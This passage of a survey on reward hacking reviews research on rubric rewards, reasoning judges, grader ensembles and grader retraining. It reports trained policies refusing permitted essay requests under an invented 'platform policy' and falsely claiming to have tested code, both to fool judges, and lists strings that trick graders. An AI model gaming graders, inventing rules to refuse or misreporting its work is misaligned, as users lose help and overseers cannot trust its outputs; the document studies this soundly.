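If rubrics mostly reward inclusion, one remedy is to give more weight to what an answer should avoid. Ryu and colleagues raised the weights of the existing avoidance criteria, but the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, perhaps because the rubrics had so few such criteria. Instead adding two general criteria to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one against unnecessary content, raised it to 4.3%. A true-or-false criterion may be too blunt, because an answer that fails it for one unnecessary sentence loses no more points for adding ten others.

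Their own method, FORK, assesses the answer sentence by sentence. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. If three sentences all tell the user to call an ambulance, each gets a third. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit passes a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and recall is the usual rubric score. The reward combines them as

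reward = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of 0.80 but a precision of 0.25 scores 0.38, while one with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.60 scores 0.65. The policy trained this way wrote answers averaging 3,533 characters and won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained policy. It met 32.5% of the rubric by weight, slightly less than the 35.7% met by the policy trained with the standard reward.

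Much of this gain doesn't depend on FORK's details. A policy trained with a simpler reward, for which the grader chose between its answer and the untrained policy's by considering coverage, necessity and correctness, had a win rate of 65.4%, though it met only 27.5% of the rubric. The test also favours both methods, since it measures much the same qualities they reward.

Other criteria can outweigh a penalty but not a veto. *CARE* (2026) describes a reward that falls to zero if the answer violates any criterion written to prevent hacking. In the chest-pain example, a veto on suggesting that the user drive would reduce answer C's score from 0.60 to 0. This removes any reward for the forbidden behavior, but a good answer also scores 0 if the verifier wrongly marks it as breaking the rule.

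*LongTraceRL* (2026) tested the effect of giving rubric credit only when the final answer was correct, using questions about long documents. Policies trained with this condition averaged 59.0 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.1 without it. Total training reward was higher without the condition because wrong answers could also earn rubric credit, and the policy drifted toward listing plausible names from the documents.

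### Changing the rubric during training

A developer can't anticipate every bad habit that a policy will develop, but may be able to add criteria as the habits appear. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues automated this in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). For each prompt, they paired eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini listed the differences that the existing rubric didn't cover and turned them into new criteria, and a further step removed duplicates. They then added about eight new criteria per prompt to the human-written ones before updating the policy. One new criterion discouraged listing too many details.

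They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on general prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with another model's. The last column adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
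| The same, plus a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the starting policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |

New criteria improved both the raw and adjusted win rates, but the adjusted gains are small. The fixed rubrics raised the raw win rate by 16 points but didn't raise the adjusted rate, so length probably explains most of their apparent benefit. The method also did little to fix the problem that Ryu and colleagues studied. In their medical runs, it raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 10.6%, and the answers still averaged 8,736 characters. The instructions to o3-mini specify positive weights, so a new criterion can add marks for avoiding a fault but can't subtract them for committing it.

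Yang and colleagues changed the rubric with fewer resources, by ignoring a random part of it at each step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable, but no single criterion is guaranteed to count toward the policy's reward at every step. With about half the criteria removed, the average gold score late in training rose by 2.0 percentage points in medicine and 7.0 in science for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The peak scores changed much less, and quality still fell after the peak, though more slowly.

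### Checking criteria by program

A program can score some criteria without a language model's judgment, by comparing a date, a number or a position in an image with the correct value. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR³, a system built at Huawei that does this for questions about images. A language model first copies the relevant value out of the policy's answer, and a program then compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't shown the correct value, so it can't copy that by mistake. It isn't shown the image either, because it might then work out the answer itself. The same language model judges the criteria that no program can check.

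The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter policy on three datasets and averaged its scores on 15 benchmarks. The untrained policy scored 73.5. When only the final answer was rewarded, the trained policies scored 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and with RLR³ they scored 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. RLR³ differs from the simpler reward in other ways, including a veto for failing an essential criterion, so these gains can't be credited to the program checks alone.

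To isolate the effect of the checking programs on grading errors, the researchers ran a separate test in which the grader scored 1,000 deliberately faulty answers with and without the programs.

| Kind of faulty answer | False-positive rate without programs | With programs |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Irrelevant | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Written to fool the grader | 21.2% | 18.0% |

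On ordinary answers, the grader was about as accurate with the programs (95.0%) as without them (95.3%). The improvement on faulty answers is modest, because a program can check only the value it receives. If an answer leads the language model to extract a value that the policy never gave as its answer, the program may approve that value. On answers written to fool the grader, the false-positive rate was higher for criteria that programs checked (21.4%) than for those the judge checked (13.7%).

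## Graders that reason before they score

A rubric gives a judge narrower questions, but the judge may still have to answer each one immediately. A reasoning judge writes out its working before scoring, so it can redo a calculation or go through the user's instructions point by point. In principle, it should make fewer of the mistakes that training exploits. Researchers have trouble confirming this because the model they use to check the policy's answers may make the same mistakes as the judge.

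### How developers train a reasoning judge

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, trained their reasoning judges in two stages. The first was distillation, in which smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the scores of gpt-oss-120b, the study's gold standard.

In the second stage, the judge went through reinforcement learning of its own. It read an answer, wrote its own reasoning and a score ŝ, and earned a reward for coming close to the score s that gpt-oss-120b had given:

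reward = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

Scores run from 0 to 9, so the largest possible squared error is 81. If gpt-oss-120b gave an answer a 7, a judge that also gives it a 7 earns a reward of 1, while judges that give it a 6, a 4 or a 0 earn 0.99, 0.89 and 0.40 respectively. Because the error is squared, the penalty for missing by three points is nine times the penalty for missing by one. An output without a valid score earns −1.

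A program can compute this reward, so the judge has no grader model to fool. But the reward depends only on the final score, so a judge that reaches the right score through bad reasoning still gets the full reward. The second stage, reinforcement learning, mostly taught the judges to produce well-formed outputs. After distillation, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves without stopping. Reinforcement learning reduced this to less than 1%.

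### Judges with and without reasoning

The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that were not in the judges' training data. They used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' answers to 1,000 further prompts.

The non-reasoning judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and policies learned to exploit all of them. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, and gold scores usually peaked higher before it. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger reward models.

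Rubrics, like KL penalties, failed to stop policies from exploiting the 14-billion-parameter judge, although the rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7. gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the judge used it both in its own training and when grading the policy.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, by contrast, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then increased sharply, as did the scores from the training judges. Judged by the gold scores alone, these policies had become very good.

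### What the policy had learned

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped helping users. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model replied that "platform policy" didn't allow it to write text, including 350-word essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note that the response had correctly refused and offered alternatives. Next, it invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for and repeated many times that the refusal was right. The model used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

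In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and concluded that the refusal was appropriate. It gave the answer a 9. Although its instructions included a check for text written to win a high score, it wrote that there was "no adversarial content". Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, eventually to target this trick specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

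The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a popular benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. On its 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On its 500 difficult prompts, the policy scored only 39.1% against o3-mini. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

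The Llama policy learned a different trick when it was trained with a pairwise reasoning judge. When asked for a script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds, the policy wrote one and said it had tested the script on a Mac, although it could only write text. It then restated the user's request with extra rules, such as using exactly two headings and ending with the word "done", and gave an answer that followed them. GPT-4.1 mistook these rules for the user's own and marked down the opponent for breaking them. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, almost the same as o3.

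Liu and colleagues think the sudden rise in gold scores probably marks the point where policies discovered such tricks. If so, the policies took at least 700 steps to exploit the reasoning judges, far longer than Karpathy's 10 or 20. They did eventually exploit them, and this was harder to notice than with the non-reasoning judges because the gold scores never fell.

### Why two graders can agree on a bad answer

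A gold standard can reveal reward hacking only if it catches mistakes that the training judge makes. The non-reasoning judges apparently had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so the scores it gave fell when policies exploited them. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so policies that learned to fool them also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

Judges can share mistakes even when neither learned from the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then when one is wrong the probability that the other is wrong too is

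p + ρ(1 − p)

With an error rate p of 0.08 and a correlation ρ of 0.56 between the judges' errors, the second judge would miss about 60% of the first judge's mistakes, compared with 8% if the errors were independent. Training pushes a policy towards answers that its judge overrates, so a second judge's approval of those answers is much weaker evidence than its 92% accuracy suggests. The correlation may be different for answers from a trained policy, since Hossain and colleagues used only existing answers.

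Choosing a gold standard from another company may not help much. In the same study, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. However, an earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found more shared errors among models with the same developer or base architecture. It also found more among individually accurate models, which a developer would naturally choose as a gold standard.

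People discovered the refusals by reading the answers. Anyone who had asked for an essay would have seen at once that the answer didn't contain one.

### Copied reasoning and longer reasoning

To find out why the reasoning judges produced such different results, Liu and colleagues trained several variants. Some learned by reinforcement learning without first copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Others copied shorter reasoning that gpt-oss-120b produced at lower effort settings.

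| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8 billion, copied reasoning of about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| 8 billion, copied reasoning of about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but mixed |
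| 4 billion, copied full reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8 billion, copied full reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Very high |

A judge's agreement score on a fixed test hardly predicted the results of training policies with it. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone and the 4-billion-parameter judge trained to copy full reasoning both scored about 86, but policies exploited the first in the usual way, while policies trained with the second reached very high gold scores. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it collapsed.

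Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reasoning of the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, and has to reason at length. This is true if the aim is a high score from gpt-oss-120b. But the highest-scoring policy they inspected was refusing to write essays, so the judges that copied gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning may also have copied more of its weaknesses. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measures quality only with language models.

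Reasoning alone was not sufficient either. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning reached a higher peak than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but then got worse. When the reasoning judge was Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning, the policies quickly earned high scores from it but improved very little by the gold standard.

### Positive results for reasoning judges

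Much of the early enthusiasm for reasoning judges came from their results on fixed tests. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) describe DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own principles for each prompt and then assesses the answers against them. They first fine-tuned it on assessments that had reached the right verdict, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for scoring the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. It averaged 69.9 on four benchmarks for graders, compared with 68.6 for a scalar reward model built from the same base model and compatible data. They left using it to train a policy for future work.

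*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models as judges using reinforcement learning without distillation. The training data were 22,000 pairs of answers constructed so that the better one was known. For mathematics problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. For ordinary chat prompts, it was a reply to a distorted version of the prompt. The judge earned a reward for picking the better answer, and in some versions only if it did so with the pair shown in both orders. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.8% to 69.6% on a large benchmark of preferences and checkable answers. The paper's main results all come from testing judges on existing answers, not from using them to train a policy.

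Some newer work does include policy training. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines a reasoning judge with a reward model. One network writes an assessment of the candidate answers, and a second reads it and scores each answer. The first network earns more reward when its assessment makes the correct ranking more probable under the second network's scores. This rewards reasoning that helps the scoring, whether or not the scores the first network writes in its assessment are right.

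Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 GRPO steps with each of several graders, then used another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, to compare the results. Adjusted for length, the policy trained with their method won 56.9% of comparisons with the untrained policy and 58.5% with the policy trained on an ordinary scalar reward model. They take the second figure as a sign that the scalar model's policy had been overoptimised, since it did worse than the untrained policy. Their policy won only 51.5% of comparisons with one trained by an ordinary reasoning judge, a margin too small to show which is better given about 1,000 comparisons and a single run.

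These results favour graders that reason over one that doesn't. But 100 steps is a short run, and the gold scores in the Meta and Yale experiment didn't jump until at least step 700. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains a judge using human critiques, also tested its judges by training policies for 100 steps, though it used evaluators independent of the judges. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a reasoning judge of stories by distillation and then reinforcement learning, and used it to reward a policy that writes stories.

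### A study with the opposite result

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that judges that didn't reason usually trained better creative-writing policies than judges that did. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, which it did correctly 79% of the time. The researchers used it to label pairs of stories, then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the labels. They trained the non-reasoning judges to imitate the verdicts and used reinforcement learning for the reasoning judges.

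For about 460 steps, each policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge chose one, and the policy trained on that choice using online DPO. The researchers then rated the policies with Elo scores computed from the gold standard's judgments of pairs of stories.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak. The average lead over all eight was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and a policy of the same size, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating based on the judge's own verdicts kept rising.

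Larger policies seemed to peak sooner. Against the same reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the run.

More training could also make a judge a worse source of reward. One reasoning judge was right 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

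The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study learned by reinforcement learning alone, and policies in the Meta and Yale experiment also exploited judges trained that way. The gold standards also differed. The Meta and Yale gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it scores, and the policies it rated highest were trained by judges that had copied its reasoning. The creative-writing gold standard gives its verdict immediately, and it usually preferred policies trained by judges that did the same. In both studies, the judges whose policies rated better were those most like the gold standard. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance could account for part of their result.

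They also had a different, much larger model compare the stories from two of their settings. It showed no clear preference, choosing those from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases. This second judge was also a Qwen model that gives immediate verdicts, and no people rated the stories. In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories written by the policy with the higher gold rating began with the same line.

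## Combining several graders

One grader may overrate an answer that another scores correctly. Two graders built from different models, or trained on different data, should give similar scores to ordinary answers, which both have learned to assess. Their scores are more likely to differ on strange answers, where they can only extrapolate. A developer can therefore train the policy on scores from an ensemble of graders and lower the reward where they disagree.

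### Rules for combining scores

If k graders give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k, the reward is usually one of these:

mean:  (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum:  the lowest of r₁ … r_k

penalised mean:  mean − λ · spread

The spread is the variance or the standard deviation of the scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The table applies the rules to invented scores from three graders.

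| | Ordinary answer | Exploit that fools one grader | Exploit that fools all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 3.5, 0.4, −0.3 | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | −0.30 | 2.80 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | −0.16 | 2.99 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.84 | −0.45 | 2.84 |

Taking the mean of the three scores ranks the exploit that fools one grader above the ordinary answer, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The other rules rank that exploit well below the ordinary answer. But every rule ranks the exploit that fools all three graders above the ordinary answer. Its three scores are exactly as close together as the ordinary answer's, so a penalty for disagreement lowers its combined score by almost nothing.

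The stricter rules also have drawbacks. Under the minimum rule, a good answer gets a low score if even one grader wrongly rejects it. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one ensemble may not suit another. Reward models also have no fixed zero point, so one that happens to score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than the others do never affects the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

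### Ensembles that differ only in their random seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They adapted the experiment by Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five smaller proxies on the labels. The proxies shared the same pretrained model, data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human raters disagree.

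In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. No overoptimisation appeared when the scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalising variance, even at 12,500 answers per prompt. Taking the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

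In 3,000 steps of PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss of quality, whereas a single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. Coste and colleagues also found that, with flipped labels, the variance between the five proxies grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that some of the proxies overrated, as expected from the argument for ensembles.

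### Why pretraining matters more than fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied what makes graders differ usefully and came to a less hopeful conclusion. They used three tasks: human preferences for summaries, human preferences for dialogue, and factual accuracy in news summaries. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

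The accuracies of the 25 reward models on held-out preference data typically varied by about one percentage point or less. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers from the policy, they chose differently more than half the time. The answers that a reward model scored highest also got higher scores from other reward models that shared its pretraining run than from those that didn't. Some of a reward model's errors therefore come from pretraining, and every grader fine-tuned from the same pretrained model inherits them.

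As expected, an ensemble of five separately pretrained models caught more exploits than five fine-tunings of one model. The summarising task was tested with 3-billion-parameter reward models, averaging the ensemble's scores and using best-of-n sampling. The win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% for the average single reward model, 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the gold score fell most often with single reward models, and with separately pretrained ensembles it fell only at the smallest model size. But the gold-standard model had been trained on the same preference data as the graders. Judging the answers with a different model, PaLM 2, showed that more of the policies had got worse.

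The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse, which makes sense if the exploits that mattered fooled every member. Several plainly did:

- Dialogue policies answered with lists about half the time, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled.
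- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that says little has little to get wrong.

All five members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. On the news task, pretraining the reward models separately hardly helped, because the same simple strategy earned high scores from all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a good guide to uncertainty in borderline cases but understates it for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

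The two studies may have reached such different conclusions because of their labels. Coste and colleagues added errors by flipping labels at random, so the errors had no pattern that all five proxies could learn. But if human raters slightly prefer longer summaries, every reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Running an ensemble of five graders takes about five times as much compute as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by merging several reward models into one of the same size. They fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained model with different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints, then averaged each parameter across the copies.

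Averaging the parameters of two neural networks normally produces a useless model. It works here because the copies start from the same pretrained model and fine-tuning doesn't move their parameters far apart. The averaged model is then at least as accurate as the two copies are on average. Because the copies must share a pretrained model, the method can't use the variety between pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

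Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the copies' parameters is better than averaging their scores at suppressing features that only a few copies have learned. Suppose one copy in five learns to reward a feature that is common only in mislabelled examples. Averaging the scores leaves the feature with a fifth of its full effect. In their simplified two-layer model, averaging the parameters leaves it with a twenty-fifth, because the effect is cut to a fifth in each layer. A feature that every copy has learned keeps its full effect either way, so Ramé and colleagues warn that if every copy relies on length, the averaged model probably will too.

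They tested this on summaries, with a much larger model supplying both the preference labels and the final judgments. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The first policy's quality still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. The comparison with an ordinary ensemble is weak because that ensemble had only two members.

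Other researchers reduced the computing needed by letting the graders share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three output layers, each producing its own score, which reduced overoptimisation compared with a single score. Graders that share most of a network probably also share many errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small set of added parameters inside the network, rather than only its own last layer.

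### How much a panel is worth

The benefit of adding graders depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent graders that would average out errors as well as J correlated ones:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. If ρ is 0.4, three graders are worth 1.7 independent ones and nine are worth 2.1. No number of graders is worth more than 2.5. The figure of 0.4 is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel used only for evaluation had an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. With independent errors, that should have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand.

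Afrin and Shihab also prove that no rule can detect a shared error from the graders' scores alone. Three accurate graders might give an excellent answer scores of 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8, and three fooled graders might give a terrible answer the same scores. Any formula that uses only the scores has to return the same reward in both cases. Telling the two cases apart takes information from outside the panel, such as a known correct answer.

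Shared errors of this kind are easy to find. In the school mathematics test by Zhao and colleagues, the Llama grader accepted 83% of the worthless strings and the Qwen grader accepted 88%, so at least 71% of the strings must have passed both. Requiring the two graders to agree would have helped little, even though different companies had trained them.

### Panels from different families as the reward

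Most work on mixed panels uses them to evaluate models, but Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used one to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. A grader received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

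At first the policy graded its own work. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained with the true answers. When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then added three frozen graders, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the four graders gave to "Yes". This penalizes a single low probability more than an ordinary average does. If three graders give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.31. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had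 found formulas that most of the graders accepted, even though the graders came from four different developers.

Showing a single grader a few correct answers helped much more than adding three graders. When Rentschler and Roberts gave it the correct answer on 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithm may be part of the reason. A grader that has the correct answer can give "Yes" a probability near zero when the policy is wrong, and that penalty is far larger than the gain from raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 elsewhere. The result comes from one dataset with checkable answers, and many essay prompts have no correct answer to show the grader.

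Rubric-based training is also starting to use panels of judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that takes its reward from several judges and uses the spread between their scores in the training signal. According to the paper, earlier work with rubrics usually relied on a single judge and treated the choice of judge as a fixed detail.

A cheaper variant is to ask one grader the same question several times. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) reports that ZeroGUI, which trains models to operate software, greatly reduces false positives by accepting a result only if the grader's verdicts are unanimous. For yes-or-no verdicts, requiring unanimity is the same as taking the minimum score. This works well on random errors. If a grader accepts a certain bad answer 30% of the time, four independent verdicts will all be wrong less than 1% of the time. It helps much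 less against an exploit that the grader accepts 95% of the time, which would still get through 81% of the time.

### Uncertainty estimates from one grader

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty if it predicts a range of scores instead of one number. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the reward, to keep the policy to answers the reward model has learned to assess. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict several points of the score distribution. The median is the score, and the width of the predicted range is the uncertainty, which the method uses to stabilise GRPO.

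*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such penalties from a general principle. One version assumes that the true distribution of scores is somewhat worse than the predicted one, and applies a penalty that grows with the difference between the two. For a normal distribution, this gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the rule that Coste and colleagues used.

These methods need only one grader, but they help only if uncertainty is higher on bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models trained from different random seeds. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to find adversarial examples by seeking out disagreement. A penalty on disagreement may therefore add noise to most of training and become useful only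 once the policy starts writing strange answers.

### One stronger grader for the same cost

Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues mainly compared ensembles with single graders the size of one ensemble member, so the ensembles used about five times as much compute for grading. A developer with that much compute could run a larger grader instead. Eisenstein and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter grader, which would take less compute to run than five of their 3-billion-parameter models. It chose the preferred summary 79.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the average smaller model. On dialogue the gap was narrower, at 71.5% to 69.2%. They used the larger grader as a gold standard and never trained a policy on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have given a better reward than the ensemble.

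Afrin and Shihab came closer to comparing a panel with the best available grader, but used best-of-32 sampling instead of reinforcement learning. Five judges scored a small model's answers to 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had done best on separate problems, a difference small enough to be chance. A perfect grader would have reached 36.7%. The panel beat its average member by 2.8 percentage points, and none of the more elaborate rules for combining scores clearly beat the plain mean.

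Most of a panel's strength can also come from one member. In the same test by Zhao and colleagues, adding Claude 4 Sonnet to the Llama and Qwen graders under the minimum rule would cut the panel's rate from at least 71% to at most 4.7%. Claude's own rate is 4.7%, so using Claude alone would work as well for less money.

None of these training results shows an ensemble beating a single stronger grader that uses the same amount of compute. WARM is the most efficient ensemble, since it takes no more compute to run than one of its members, but Ramé and colleagues didn't compare it with a larger reward model. The evidence for a stronger grader is more direct, since the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained exploited gpt-oss-120b far less than GPT-4o-mini. A developer should probably use a stronger grader first, and add others only if they are nearly as good and make different mistakes on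 the policy's own answers.

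## Retraining the grader on its own mistakes

Adding graders to a panel doesn't correct the errors of each one. To do that, a developer can collect answers that a grader overrated, label them as bad and retrain the grader on them. This helps only if the developer finds the errors before the policy learns to exploit them, and can tell that the answers are bad.

### Labelling empty answers as wrong

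The simplest version is Master-RM, a grader that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject strings such as "Thought process:" as answers. They started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had released. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence as a wrong answer. One example is a statement that the problem requires finding a mode, a median and an average. Nobody had to check these labels by hand, because the first sentence of a worked solution hardly ever contains the answer.

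The table shows how often a grader with 7 billion parameters accepted the ten worthless test strings after different amounts of this training.

| Fine-tuning data | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded answers. Adding the first sentences made a clear difference only on NaturalReasoning, the set of open-domain questions, where it lowered the average rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four test sets, the rate was already 0.1% or less without them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labeled the 160,000 answers, yet it accepts two thirds of the worthless strings, so a grader can be more robust than the model that labeled its training data. The extra training did little harm to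 ordinary grading. Agreement with people barely changed (a kappa of 0.90 instead of 0.91), and accuracy on a hard test for verifiers rose from 82.5% to 84.4%.

The protection extends to some patterns outside the training data. Zhao and colleagues kept all ten test strings out of that data, and a colon or the Japanese word for "solution" looks nothing like the first sentence of an English solution. A harder test would be to search for new strings that fool the retrained grader. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to the known strings, and one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems. But they tried the new phrases only on GPT-4o, and they didn't train a policy against Master-RM.

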